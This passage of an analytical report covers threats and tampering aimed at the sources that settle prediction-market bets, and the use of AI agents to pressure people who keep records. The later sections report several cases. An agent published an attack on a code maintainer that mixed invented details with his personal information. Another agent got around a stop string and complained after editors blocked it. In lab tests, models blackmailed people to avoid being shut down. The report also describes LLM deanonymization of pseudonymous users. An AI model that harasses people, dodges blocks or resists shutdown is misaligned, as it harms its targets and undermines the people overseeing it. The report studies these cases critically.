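None of these totals measures how much anyone stood to gain from a correction, because the same contract can change hands many times. Individual positions are a better measure. The Washington Post identified two traders who would each win about $400,000 if "no" won, but did not connect either to the threats. Haim's figure of $900,000 was more than twice that, so he may have been adding up several people's bets or exaggerating.

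If the figure was accurate and a correction was certain to decide the bet, raising the chance of a correction by two percentage points was worth:

0.02 × $900,000 = $18,000

The messages cost almost nothing to send. With the penalty from the invented example near the start, a 5% chance of losing the equivalent of $200,000, the threats would have an expected cost of $10,000 and would be worthwhile. But token holders could have watched the video and voted "yes" despite a correction. If a correction would have changed the result only half the time, the same two-point rise was worth $9,000, less than the threats' expected cost.

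People who had not yet bet could also have profited from threatening him. On 15 March "yes" was trading at 99.75 cents, according to Polyguana's *Will Iran strike Israel on March 10?* (2026), so "no" would have cost about a quarter of a cent. If enough contracts were for sale, $1,000 would have bought 400,000 of them. A two-percentage-point rise in the chance of "no" would then have been worth $8,000, eight times the stake. Bets on a false outcome are therefore cheapest for someone who thinks they can change the record when other traders are almost certain of the truth.

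### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle

Météo-France, the French weather service, runs an automatic station at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris. Polymarket used the station's readings to settle bets on the city's highest temperature each day. The recorded temperature suddenly jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April 2026 and by 5°C on the evening of 15 April, and each jump set the day's high.

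The second jump was especially odd. The temperature had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and had fallen to 16.9°C before it rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, while humidity dropped sharply, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area recorded the spike.

A trader had bet $119 that the day's high would exceed 18°C and made a profit of $21,398. The bet was 20 times the trader's usual amount, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). After meteorologists ruled out a natural cause, the trader deleted the account. Bets on the two days totaled about $1.4 million, and each day drew more than double the usual amount for Paris that month.

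Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police, alleging tampering with an automated data system. Traders speculated that someone had used a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. The police were investigating in April, and neither the method nor the culprit was known. On 19 April Polymarket began using readings from Le Bourget, another Paris airport.

The bettors needed the temperature reading to change for only a few minutes, but pilots and air traffic controllers rely on the same instruments for take-offs and landings. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who helped raise the alarm, warned that false readings could be dangerous. He had noticed the jump because his company certifies insurance policies that pay out when the station's readings meet set conditions. Policyholders had a financial interest in those readings before Polymarket bettors did, but insurers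 know who their policyholders are.

### Pushing the price of bitcoin

The best evidence of repeated tampering involves the price of bitcoin. On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if bitcoin is worth more at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Suppose a trader holds 100,000 of these contracts, and bitcoin is slightly below its starting price with ten seconds left. The trader can buy enough bitcoin on a large exchange to push the price above where it started, collect $100,000, and then sell the bitcoin, perhaps at a small loss.

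Dai and colleagues looked for this pattern on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After the contract's launch, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%. The increase was almost four times as large in windows where the bet was nearly even, when pushing the price was most likely to decide the outcome. The price partly moved back within ten seconds, which suggests that the trades did not reflect real news.

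The researchers classed the tenth of windows with the most unusual last-second trading, about 1,600, as manipulated. They then looked at bets in which one side had a 90% to 100% chance of winning just before the close. The favoured side lost 34% of the time when the last-second trading pushed against it, compared with 1% in normal windows. Hedging does not easily explain this, because traders have little risk left to offset when a bet is nearly decided.

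The study also identified 821 accounts, out of about 243,000, that together gained $8.2 million in the manipulated windows over two months. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. These figures are the weakest part of the evidence, because the researchers chose the accounts for having made money in those windows, and some of the owners may simply have been lucky.

A change in Polymarket's rules provides a better test. On 14 August, Polymarket began settling the contract on bitcoin's average price over the last 60 seconds, so pushing the price for ten seconds had only a sixth of its former effect. The signs of manipulation then largely disappeared. They had also been mostly absent from Polymarket's 15-minute contract, where the last-second jump was about 7%. Their decline after the rule change makes it very likely that traders had been moving the price to win bets, whichever accounts were responsible.

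### The case for these markets

Supporters of prediction markets argue that people think harder about a forecast when they have money on it. Kota cites research finding that markets came closer than polls to the result 74% of the time across five American presidential elections. Dai and colleagues review other studies, which found that attempts to manipulate a market's odds faded quickly. Such attempts could even make the odds more accurate, because a manipulator who pushes a price too high lets better-informed traders profit by betting against it.

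That defence works only if the truth determines who gets paid. A trader who knew that Russia had not taken the junction in Myrnohrad and bet "no" would still have lost. Accurate odds before an event therefore do not ensure that bets on it are settled correctly.

Only 1.5% of proposed outcomes draw objections, which suggests that most contracts settle without trouble, and supporters can also cite this as evidence that abuse is rare. But an outcome can go unchallenged because someone has already corrupted the source, and a reporter who took a bribe would not report it. Other kinds of cheating may be common. More than 150 accounts may have traded on secret American military information, according to research described by Gillison (2026) in *More than 150 Polymarket wallets may have traded on military secrets*. This suggests that people with special access are willing to use it for bets, though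 it is not evidence of pressure on record-keepers, because insider trading does not alter the record.

A third defence is that other institutions create the same incentives. Argentina's government saved money on its bonds by reporting low inflation, and athletes receive abuse from people who bet on sport. Traders manipulated the prices that settle ordinary financial contracts long before Polymarket existed. Banning prediction markets would not remove these problems.

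Prediction markets attach large sums to facts that nobody previously had a reason to falsify, such as the exact cause of an explosion in some woods. The people who report these facts have no reason to expect an attack and no budget for defending themselves. Techdirt argues that some bettors will find it easier and cheaper to falsify information than to accept a loss. This is most likely with minor facts that depend on one person or one instrument.

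### AI systems that settle bets

Human checking is slow and expensive, so developers have tested language models as a replacement. Kota reports that a system from Chainlink Labs settled sports questions with 99.7% accuracy, but politics and cryptocurrency questions with only 84% to 85%. A bot for UMA was correct about 90% of the time and cost around half a cent per decision.

In his own test, Kota gave GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 up to ten web sources for each of 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already settled. All three models are well behind the best systems of late 2026, so current models would probably do better. Combining their votes, weighted by each model's confidence, gave the best accuracy, at 83.43%. When the models debated their answers, accuracy fell to about 76%, because some models switched from right answers to wrong ones that others had given confidently.

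The models were much more accurate when all three agreed with high confidence. This happened on 47% of the questions, and they got 97.87% of those right, or all but about 12 of roughly 560. Kota proposes settling such questions automatically and sending the rest to people.

This is a sensible way to catch honest mistakes but a poor defence against pressure. All three models use the same sources, so if Fabian had changed his report, they would probably all have relied on the new version, and the system would have treated the question as easy. Human voters can be fooled too, but one of them might watch the video or ask why the report had changed.

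Using AI to settle bets also gives bettors a reason to alter any page that its search tool might find. If an event has had little coverage, a bettor might only need to publish several pages with a false account, rather than threaten the reporter, since chatbots have repeated propaganda on topics that reliable sources barely cover. The reporter might then be safer, but readers looking for the facts would find more false pages.

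Liu and colleagues concentrate on corrupt voting. They propose that people who vote on a disputed contract should have to put money at risk, and that controlling the vote should cost at least as much as a false result could earn. If a simple majority decided a contract on which cheats could gain $900,000, voters would need to stake about $1.8 million in total. Anyone who thought the result was wrong could pay a deposit to have a trusted reviewer examine it. The reviewer could take money from anyone who voted for a false result and use it to compensate the traders who lost.

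This looked affordable in a simulation based on past Polymarket disputes. Under the main assumptions, rewarding voters for their work cost no more than about $120 per contract for 99% of the contracts the system accepted. But honest voters would still depend on the report or map named in the rules. If corrupting the vote costs $900,000 and frightening a reporter costs almost nothing, the reporter becomes the obvious target. The reviewer would need to be able to ask why a source had changed, as well as what it now showed.

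### Safer sources and rules

After Polymarket moved to Le Bourget, its Paris bets still depended on one thermometer. Using the middle reading from three stations would be safer, because someone would have to heat two of them to change the result. Averaging worked for bitcoin because the price changes constantly and manipulating it for long is expensive. Averaging can't protect a news report, because the report either describes a missile strike or doesn't.

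The Institute for the Study of War now puts a notice on its map while staff are editing and another when the day's version is final. The notices help honest readers, but an unauthorised edit made overnight could still appear under the second one. If the contract had used the map as it stood 24 hours after the deadline, it would have avoided the Myrnohrad payout, because staff had removed the false advance by the next morning. A delay would not have stopped Haim, who would have had another day to send threats.

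Record-keepers have little power to opt out. The institute told 404 Media that it "strenuously objects" to the use of its maps for betting. But a contract on the whole of Myrnohrad that ran until 31 December 2025 named the same map as its main source, according to Struct's *Will Russia capture all of Myrnohrad by December 31*. The contract's rules may date from before the false edit. The Ukrainian mapping group DeepState had more success with Polyglobe, a separate tool for Polymarket traders, which added DeepState's map on 25 November. Kyiv Post's *A War Turned Into a Global Casino* reports that DeepState objected within about a day, and that Polyglobe's developers apologised and removed the map. Polymarket's rules for both Myrnohrad contracts nevertheless named DeepState's map as a backup.

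Newsrooms can ban staff from betting on the news, but that would not protect a reporter from strangers who have already placed their bets. A ban would address another of Fabian's worries, that reporters might trade on confidential information, and would remove one motive for slanting a story.

In March 2026, partly in response to bets on the Iran strikes, US Senator Chris Murphy and Representative Greg Casar proposed the BETS OFF Act, which would ban betting on sensitive government operations. Other members of Congress proposed a "Death Bets Act" to ban markets on war and political violence. Such laws might have prevented the contract on the missile Fabian reported on, but they would not cover bets on the weather.

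The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these exchanges in the United States, can already find that contracts involving war or assassination are against the public interest. In August the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a non-profit research group, urged it to stop betting on war. American law also requires every listed contract to be "not readily susceptible to manipulation", a standard that the CFTC's staff reaffirmed for these markets in 2026. A strict reading would rule out contracts that depend on one thermometer or one reporter's wording.

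The CFTC has also reportedly been investigating "mention markets", where people bet on whether someone will say a particular word. Kalshi responded by suspending its sports mention markets, according to Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026). These contracts are easy to manipulate because the speaker can decide the outcome.

American rules have limited reach, however. The Paris bet was made on Polymarket's overseas exchange, which NPR describes as unregulated. Dozens of American states have sued to have prediction markets treated as gambling, but a state court would struggle to protect a reporter in Israel from a bettor who could be in any country.

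Catching offenders may therefore matter more than banning particular contracts. American prosecutors have charged a soldier with turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 by betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Polymarket has referred dozens of its own traders to the Justice Department (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*). If the exchange could also identify people who threaten reporters, the chance of punishment would rise. In the $900,000 example, raising that chance from 5% to 10% would increase the expected penalty from $10,000 to $20,000, which exceeds the value of a two-point rise in the chance of a correction.

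## AI agents as a means of pressure, 2024 to 2026

The gamblers who threatened the Israeli reporter Emanuel Fabian had to research his family, write to him repeatedly and pose as other people. An AI agent can now do parts of this work. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a publishing account, so it can carry out many steps with little supervision. In February 2026, an agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. Researchers have also used agents to identify people from their posts for a few dollars per person. Nobody has yet documented an agent forcing a change to a factual record.

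### The volunteer behind XZ Utils

Many Linux systems include XZ Utils, a free tool for compressing files. Lasse Collin created it and maintained it alone, without pay. His position resembled that of a volunteer who looks after an obscure Wikipedia article, because any stranger could write to him and he had no employer to share the work or defend him.

A user called Jia Tan sent Collin a harmless change in October 2021 and several more over the following months. From April 2022 two other accounts, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, pressed Collin to add Tan's work faster, according to Dark Reading's *Attacker Social-Engineered Backdoor Code Into XZ Utils*. According to a write-up quoted in Schneier's *XZ Utils Backdoor*, Kumar had never posted to the project's mailing list before, and neither had several people who backed him.

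Cox quotes the emails in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*. On 19 May 2022 Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of the tool. Collin apologised the same day for being slow, wrote that his "resources are too limited" and said Tan might have a bigger role in future. Kumar complained again on 27 May, and on 7 June he wrote, "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer."

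The Intercept (2024) reported that Tan eventually became co-maintainer and could add code without anyone's approval. Tan used that position to add a backdoor, a hidden way into the computers that run the program. An engineer at Microsoft discovered it by chance in March 2024, before most Linux systems had installed it.

Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, treats Tan, Kumar and Ens as fictitious identities in one operation. Nobody has publicly established who ran them. Kumar and Ens made no threats, and their complaint was partly fair, because Collin was slow and admitted it. Their messages were still a form of pressure, because much of their force came from the false impression that several separate users had lost patience.

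The operation needed someone to pick a maintainer who worked alone, notice that he was overstretched, write to him, pose as several people and keep going for more than two years. Kumar sent his emails before ChatGPT existed, and a handful was enough. Tan's long period of useful programming, which earned Collin's trust, took the most effort. Coding agents could now do much of that programming, and an agent that made good edits to an encyclopedia for two years might earn trust there the same way.

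### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing graphs in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, had written up a small possible speed improvement as an exercise for beginners. In February 2026 an AI agent submitted code for it from an account called MJ Rathbun. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. Matplotlib requires a person who understands the change to vouch for any new code, so Shambaugh closed the submission.

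The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog. Shambaugh's first account of the affair, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), reprinted by the AI Incident Database, quotes parts of the agent's post, which accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". The agent had looked through his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, searched the web for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. It then linked to the post in the discussion of the rejected code and added, "Judge the code, not the coder." Willison (2026), an independent developer, quoted that comment in a post with the same title as Shambaugh's.

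The request to judge the code was an argument, and a reasonable one if the code was good. The rest was pressure, because an attack on Shambaugh's character would have hurt him just as much even if his decision had been right. The pressure failed, and the maintainers later decided that the speed improvement was too fragile and machine-dependent to accept from anyone. The agent published an apology but kept sending code to other projects.

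Shambaugh was unusually well prepared. He already knew that a program had written the post, so he did not worry that an obsessive stranger might come to his house. He had removed his details from data brokers' files, and he had time to write a long reply that same day. He estimates, from impression rather than a survey, that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its post. This suggests that the attack persuaded some readers who had seen only one side.

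### Did a person order it?

About a week later the agent's operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously and described the agent as a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. The agent switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it was doing. The operator claimed to have sent it mostly replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator also claimed not to have ordered the attack or read it before it appeared, and to have told the agent to be more professional once people complained. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for another six days.

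The operator also shared the file that set the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down when it was right. It contained no instructions to harm anyone and none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without instructions or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. His main evidence is the account's activity, which he plotted with help from a reader. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in.

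A person could not type steadily for 59 hours, so a program almost certainly ran the account. The activity is much weaker evidence about who had the idea, because it would look the same if the operator had sent the agent one sentence of instructions. The operator could message the agent throughout, and is the only source for what those messages contained.

Others were more doubtful. In *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, published before the operator came forward, 404 Media said there was no way to know whether the agent had acted alone or a person had written the post. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might write such a post by itself but added that an operator could easily ask for one.

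Shambaugh argues that whether someone ordered the attack or the agent acted on its own hardly matters to future targets, since a stranger can now have such an attack written cheaply. He is right about the cost, but the distinction does matter for prevention. Fear of punishment may deter someone from ordering an attack, while an operator who isn't watching the agent first needs a reason to watch it.

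By 21 February the agent's profile carried a notice that it would stop all activity. The operator had deleted the virtual machine the agent ran on, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). Shambaugh had found some clues to the operator's location and background but did not publish them because he did not want a witch hunt.

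### The quotations Shambaugh never gave

On 13 February the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the attack that quoted sentences Shambaugh had never written or said. Benj Edwards, one of its two authors, explained that he had been ill and in a hurry, and had mistaken a ChatGPT paraphrase of Shambaugh's blog for the original. The site removed the article the same day and two days later published an editor's note admitting that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations. It then dismissed Edwards, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

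This is the only part of the affair in which AI put false statements into a news report, and nobody had pressed for them. Wikipedia's editors could have cited the quotations if Shambaugh had not noticed them. Removing the article led some readers to conclude that the attack itself never happened as Shambaugh described, so he asked the site to restore the text and say exactly what had been wrong with it.

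### An agent blocked on Wikipedia

In early March 2026 an account called TomWikiAssist edited English Wikipedia's coverage of AI safety and forecasting and created several new articles. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the one on Long Bets, a prediction project, as AI writing. When they raised this on 6 March, the account replied that it was an agent built with Anthropic's model Claude and OpenClaw. One editor posted a string of characters that makes Claude stop responding, and another blocked the account. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reconstructs what followed.

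Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own talk page. When an editor asked there what the agent was for, it answered at length and named its supposed operator. Another editor tried the string again, but it failed, apparently because the operator had changed the agent's code. The agent then posted a complaint about the editor's conduct, objecting to the word "clanker", an insult for robots, and describing the string as harassment. It also called requests for its operator's identity an attack on a private person, although it had already given a name. It could not file a formal complaint while blocked, so it asked uninvolved editors to do so. It then lost access to the talk page as well.

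After the block, the agent posted on a blog, where it called the block "fair" but described the editors' questions as an interrogation. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes another passage, in which the agent complained about questions over whether it was "real enough to have made those choices". The operator, an executive at a financial AI company, said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026). Reports that an agent published complaints about Wikipedia's editors are accurate, but the idea may well have come from a person.

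The complaint put little pressure on the editors. It relied on Wikipedia's own rules, and they could reject it and lose only time. The agent did not threaten them or look into their lives. The block stood, and the Long Bets article now redirects to another page.

Complaints from AI agents take up volunteers' time, because an agent can produce another one in seconds but a person has to read it. By late March, more than 36 editors had written over 140 comments in a wider discussion of how to handle AI agents.

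On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It ignored warnings and concealed its origin with residential IP addresses. It stopped editing and administrators blocked it. The next day Wikipedia adopted a guideline against using language models to write or rewrite articles, with exceptions for copy-editing and translation. Editors caught both accounts because their text looked like AI writing, so these two cases don't show how many better-disguised agents are editing.

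### Finding the person behind a pseudonym

The Heritage Foundation's plan to identify Wikipedia editors from their writing and hacked passwords would have taken skilled people a lot of time. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can identify people from what they write online.

Their first test used 338 people on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. All of them had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew who they were. A language model summarised each person's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then had to work out who the person was or decline to guess. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly. The researchers report two measures:

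recall = correct names ÷ people it could have named = 226 ÷ 338 = 67%

precision = correct names ÷ all names given = 226 ÷ 251 = 90%

Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. On two smaller groups of Reddit users, recall was between 25% and 52%.

The researchers also built a system for matching accounts in bulk and gave it 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When set so that 99% of its proposed matches were correct, it found 45% of the true matches. An older statistical method, adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%. A larger pool of candidates gave only limited protection. When 90% of its proposed matches were correct, the system found 68% of the true matches among 1,000 candidates, about the best result in the study, and 55% among 89,000.

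The system matched accounts far more often when people had written more. In another test, the researchers split the film comments of each of 9,781 Reddit users into two artificial accounts, and the system reunited only 8.5% of the pairs at 90% precision. The figure was 3.1% for users who had mentioned a single film in both halves and 48.1% for those who had mentioned at least ten. A further test split Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later account, a year apart. The system linked about a third of those pairs at 99% precision, so starting a new account may not be enough to escape attention.

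Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the Hacker News users were easier to identify than most, since people who link to their LinkedIn profiles aren't trying to hide their identities. The researchers also tested the agent on interviews with 33 scientists, which Anthropic had published with identifying details removed. The agent appeared to identify nine of the scientists correctly, named the wrong person for two, and refused or gave no name for the other 22.

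None of these tests involved Wikipedia editors. An edit to an article seldom mentions the editor's job or home town. But active editors also leave years of talk-page comments, a list of the subjects that interest them and the time of every edit. An editor who has chatted on talk pages about work, studies or travel is therefore probably at risk, more so than one who has only corrected articles.

Wrong names could be a bigger problem than 90% precision suggests. Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to harder targets even though the success rate may not. In the Hacker News test, the agent gave a wrong name for about 7.4% of its targets. If someone ran it on 1,000 Wikipedia editors and it correctly identified only 10% of them, at the same error rate it would name 100 editors correctly and 74 wrongly, so more than four in ten of the names would be false.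 A court might throw out such a list, but a harasser might not check it, and the police in Minsk could question everyone on it.

### Learning what someone fears

Haim used details of Fabian's home and family to threaten him. Searches that identify an editor can also turn up details like these, but an attacker still has to work out which ones would make the person give in. The matplotlib agent did this clumsily, using what it found about Shambaugh to argue that he was "better than this", which was unlikely to frighten him.

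Laboratory tests have produced something closer to blackmail. Shambaugh recalls in his first post that models in Anthropic's 2025 tests tried to avoid being shut down by threatening to expose extramarital affairs. Anthropic called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely. The tests are evidence that a model can turn a private fact it has been given into a threat, but not that an agent can discover what a real stranger is afraid of.

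### Posing as many people

The best-documented harassment campaigns involving AI are Chinese. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the company banned a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT to polish internal reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the government. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models that the operators ran themselves.

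Some of the targets publish factual records. Li Ying, a dissident known online as Teacher Li, relays news from China on X, and the group Safeguard Defenders publishes research on human rights. The operators also claimed to have created a website listing the personal details of more than 20 dissidents. Another tactic was to falsely announce the death of the dissident Jie Lijian, with a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone, and false reports of his death did spread in 2023. Operators posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident in the United States. They also forged county court documents to get social media posts taken down, though Taiwan News notes that they never fully carried out this plan.

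OpenAI partly confirmed one of the operators' claims about their results. They said they had provoked the X user Hui Bo into arguments and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI found that X had restricted his account but could not confirm the reason.

AI's part in these operations is hard to measure, but people clearly did much of the work. The user mostly asked ChatGPT to edit reports, and the posts that OpenAI traced did not appear to come from its models. Ben Nimmo, who led the investigation, called the operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained" in Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). His description fits a large bureaucracy better than an automated system. The staff who wrote the reports may also have exaggerated their achievements to please their superiors.

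The user had also asked for help with a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. The plan included sending Japanese politicians complaints from invented foreign residents. ChatGPT refused, and the campaign seems to have gone ahead with other tools, though it is unclear whether anyone sent the complaints. The social media posts reached almost nobody. The YouTube videos had fewer than ten views each, and the most popular image that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108.

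AI agents could also send comments in the names of invented residents to a government agency consulting the public on a new rule. An agency that counts comments for and against the rule would be easy to mislead, but one that looks only for new evidence would lose little more than the time spent reading them.

In June OpenAI described a second group, probably staff of a private company that works for Chinese provincial governments. They posed online as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks, and asked ChatGPT for short insults aimed at Li Ying. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on him. Most of the group's posts that OpenAI found got little or no response, according to its report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

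OpenAI has an interest in showing that its safeguards work, and it mainly sees what people do with its own models. An operator who uses only freely downloadable models would not appear in its records. Surveys of journalists, such as UN Women's, do not fill that gap, because a target can seldom tell who or what wrote a message.

### The forecast of AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) predict much more automated campaigns. *Science* published the article in 2026, and Maria Ressa is one of its 22 authors. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their wording, and adapt to people's reactions. The agents also need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

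The article predicts that a swarm of AI agents could cheaply send journalists, academics and politicians a stream of personalised abuse that looks like spontaneous public anger. Targets might withdraw from public life before anyone realised the anger was artificial. Swarms might also spread doubt about election commissions, courts and statistics offices until people accept emergency measures such as a postponed election.

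Schroeder, Cha and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms, governments and the public respond. Their own historical example, Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, is a reason for caution, because 1% of users saw 70% of its content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They suggest that AI could remove the limits of cost and speed that held back such human-run campaigns, which is plausible, but faster writing does not by itself give an unknown account an audience.

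In October 2026 there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale, according to Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*. They expect mixed operations to come first, with people supplying local knowledge, judgement and credible accounts, and AI supplying translation, volume and variety. The Chinese operations already look somewhat like this.

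The same article cites research from Mali and Ethiopia, which found that fact-checkers were avoiding sensitive political claims because of pressure and a lack of reliable sources. Such pressure, which doesn't require AI, affects which claims get a verdict.

### Keeping up the pressure

The matplotlib agent ran for 59 hours without a break and was still submitting code a week after the attack. TomWikiAssist answered editors' questions days after they blocked it. Because software does not get bored, it would have an advantage over a volunteer who edits in the evenings.

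But agents need accounts and someone to pay for their models. The operators of the campaign against Takaichi counted almost 200 accounts removed by platforms in its first few days. Administrators ended TomWikiAssist's complaint by closing its talk page, and the matplotlib agent stopped when its operator deleted it. No documented agent has spent months trying to influence one person, as Tan and Kumar did.

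### Do agents make pressure cheaper?

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that agents have changed much so far. People set up all the agents in these cases and may have asked for the worst of the output. An early study from Tsinghua University, which Shambaugh cites, estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents. Abuse was also easy before AI, as the campaign against Ressa showed, and Haim needed only WhatsApp. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, probably because some accounts were more popular.

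Cheaper messages probably make little difference, as the sceptics argue, because messages were already a small part of a campaign's cost. Agents could save much more on research. At the prices Lermen and colleagues paid, trying to identify 100 editors would cost $100 to $400, while a human investigator could need hours for each. Someone who would previously have investigated only a prominent opponent could afford to look into every volunteer who has edited a particular article.

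Agents may also make their operators harder to catch. In the earlier invented example of a $100,000 gain, if the chance of a $200,000 penalty fell from 5% to 1%, a campaign would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a change by more than 2.5 percentage points, instead of 10.5. The two cases from early 2026 give mixed evidence. The person behind the matplotlib agent has stayed anonymous, but TomWikiAssist published a name without being asked for one.

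The sceptics' case is weakest where it relies on safeguards. ChatGPT's refusal did not stop the campaign against Takaichi. The matplotlib agent used models from several providers and wrote its attack without any known trick to disable their safeguards. A model may refuse a direct request to insult a named person but still write an insult when an agent's broader instructions tell it to defend its work. One agent is limited evidence of this difference, but it does mean that refusals in chat are a poor guide to what agents will do.

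### No forced change to a factual record so far

In no documented case has an AI agent coerced someone into changing a factual record. The matplotlib agent pressured a volunteer, but the dispute was over software, and he refused. TomWikiAssist edited an encyclopedia, but its complaint changed nothing there. ChatGPT's false quotations reached a news site by accident. The Chinese operators used AI while harassing people who publish news and research, but OpenAI does not report that Li Ying or Safeguard Defenders withdrew anything.

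A successful case would be hard to notice, because a softened sentence in a news report contains no malicious code for anyone to find. Collin's case did involve such code, and he still had no proof for almost two years that the impatient users were part of an attack. It was discovered only because an engineer found the backdoor.

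## What record-keepers have built to protect themselves

Lasse Collin was a target because he alone decided who could change XZ Utils. The gamblers threatened Emanuel Fabian because they believed he could get his report changed. Most defences either spread such decisions among more people or make the decision-makers harder to find. Wikipedia has built the most defences, although its editors designed the oldest ones to stop vandals rather than governments or gamblers.

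### Sources, locks and sock-puppet hunts

Wikipedia requires sources and generally settles disputes in open discussion, which makes threats and bribes less useful. An editor who gives in still needs a citation, and other editors can restore the old text, as one did after Rémi Mathis deleted the article on the French radio station.

Some evidence that Wikipedia's editorial norms help protect it comes from the war in Ukraine. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (2025) cites interviews in which experienced editors of English Wikipedia reported disruptive accounts on both sides but no sign of a state-run operation, and it credits those norms. But interviews can only reveal operations that the editors noticed.

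Administrators can also lock a page. The most common lock, semi-protection, keeps out accounts that are less than four days old or have made fewer than ten edits. A stricter one requires accounts to be at least 30 days old and have made at least 500 edits, and English Wikipedia uses it across its coverage of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Under full protection, only administrators can edit.

These locks stop throwaway accounts, whether a person or an AI agent runs them. They don't help an experienced editor who has been threatened, and they leave fewer people able to undo the edits that editor makes under pressure. A patient attacker can also qualify to edit locked pages, since 500 harmless edits in 30 days is about 17 a day, which an agent can easily make.

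*Protection from Evil and Good* (Ruprechter, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) compared articles that administrators locked on request with similar ones they refused to lock. Locks helped good articles, which tended to get worse when left open, and harmed poor ones, which tended to improve. Fewer than 1% of pages are locked at any time, but those pages received about 15% of all views in 2022. The researchers scored quality with a program that rates an article's structure and text, so their result is weak evidence on whether locks keep out a single false word.

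Stricter rules also turn away people who would have helped. *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (Hill and Shaw, 2020) studied 136 wikis on the hosting site Wikia that began to require an account. Bad edits fell sharply, but most of the edits the rule deterred were good. Even people who already had accounts contributed less. Many of these wikis covered games and television shows, so the effect on an encyclopedia may differ. An article in The Signpost reports that new registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, but it doesn't show that tighter rules caused the fall.

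An editor who suspects that one person is running several accounts can open a sockpuppet investigation. Under Wikipedia's guide to filing these, the editor provides evidence from the accounts' edits, and administrators decide whether to act. This process defends against the tactic used on Collin, who thought several separate users had lost patience with him. ISD's *Identifying Sock Puppets on Wikipedia* (2024) suggests using software to find accounts whose edits are unusually similar in meaning, but says human investigators would still have to follow up. Such software would probably catch fewer accounts if an AI model gave each one its own style.

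Administrators also block open proxies, servers that hide a visitor's real internet address. Since 2020, automated blocks of these proxies have made up most of Wikipedia's blocking, according to a research summary in The Signpost. Wikipedia also blocked users of the anonymity network Tor, as Tran and colleagues (2022) noted in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*. An editor in Minsk may need the same tools as someone running sock-puppet accounts, and administrators can't tell the two apart by address alone.

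### Hiding an editor's internet address

English Wikipedia introduced temporary accounts on 4 November 2025. They protect people who edit without logging in, whose IP addresses used to appear beside their edits. Bri, Soni and HaeB (2025) had announced the launch date in *Board shuffles, LLM blocks increase, IPs are going away*.

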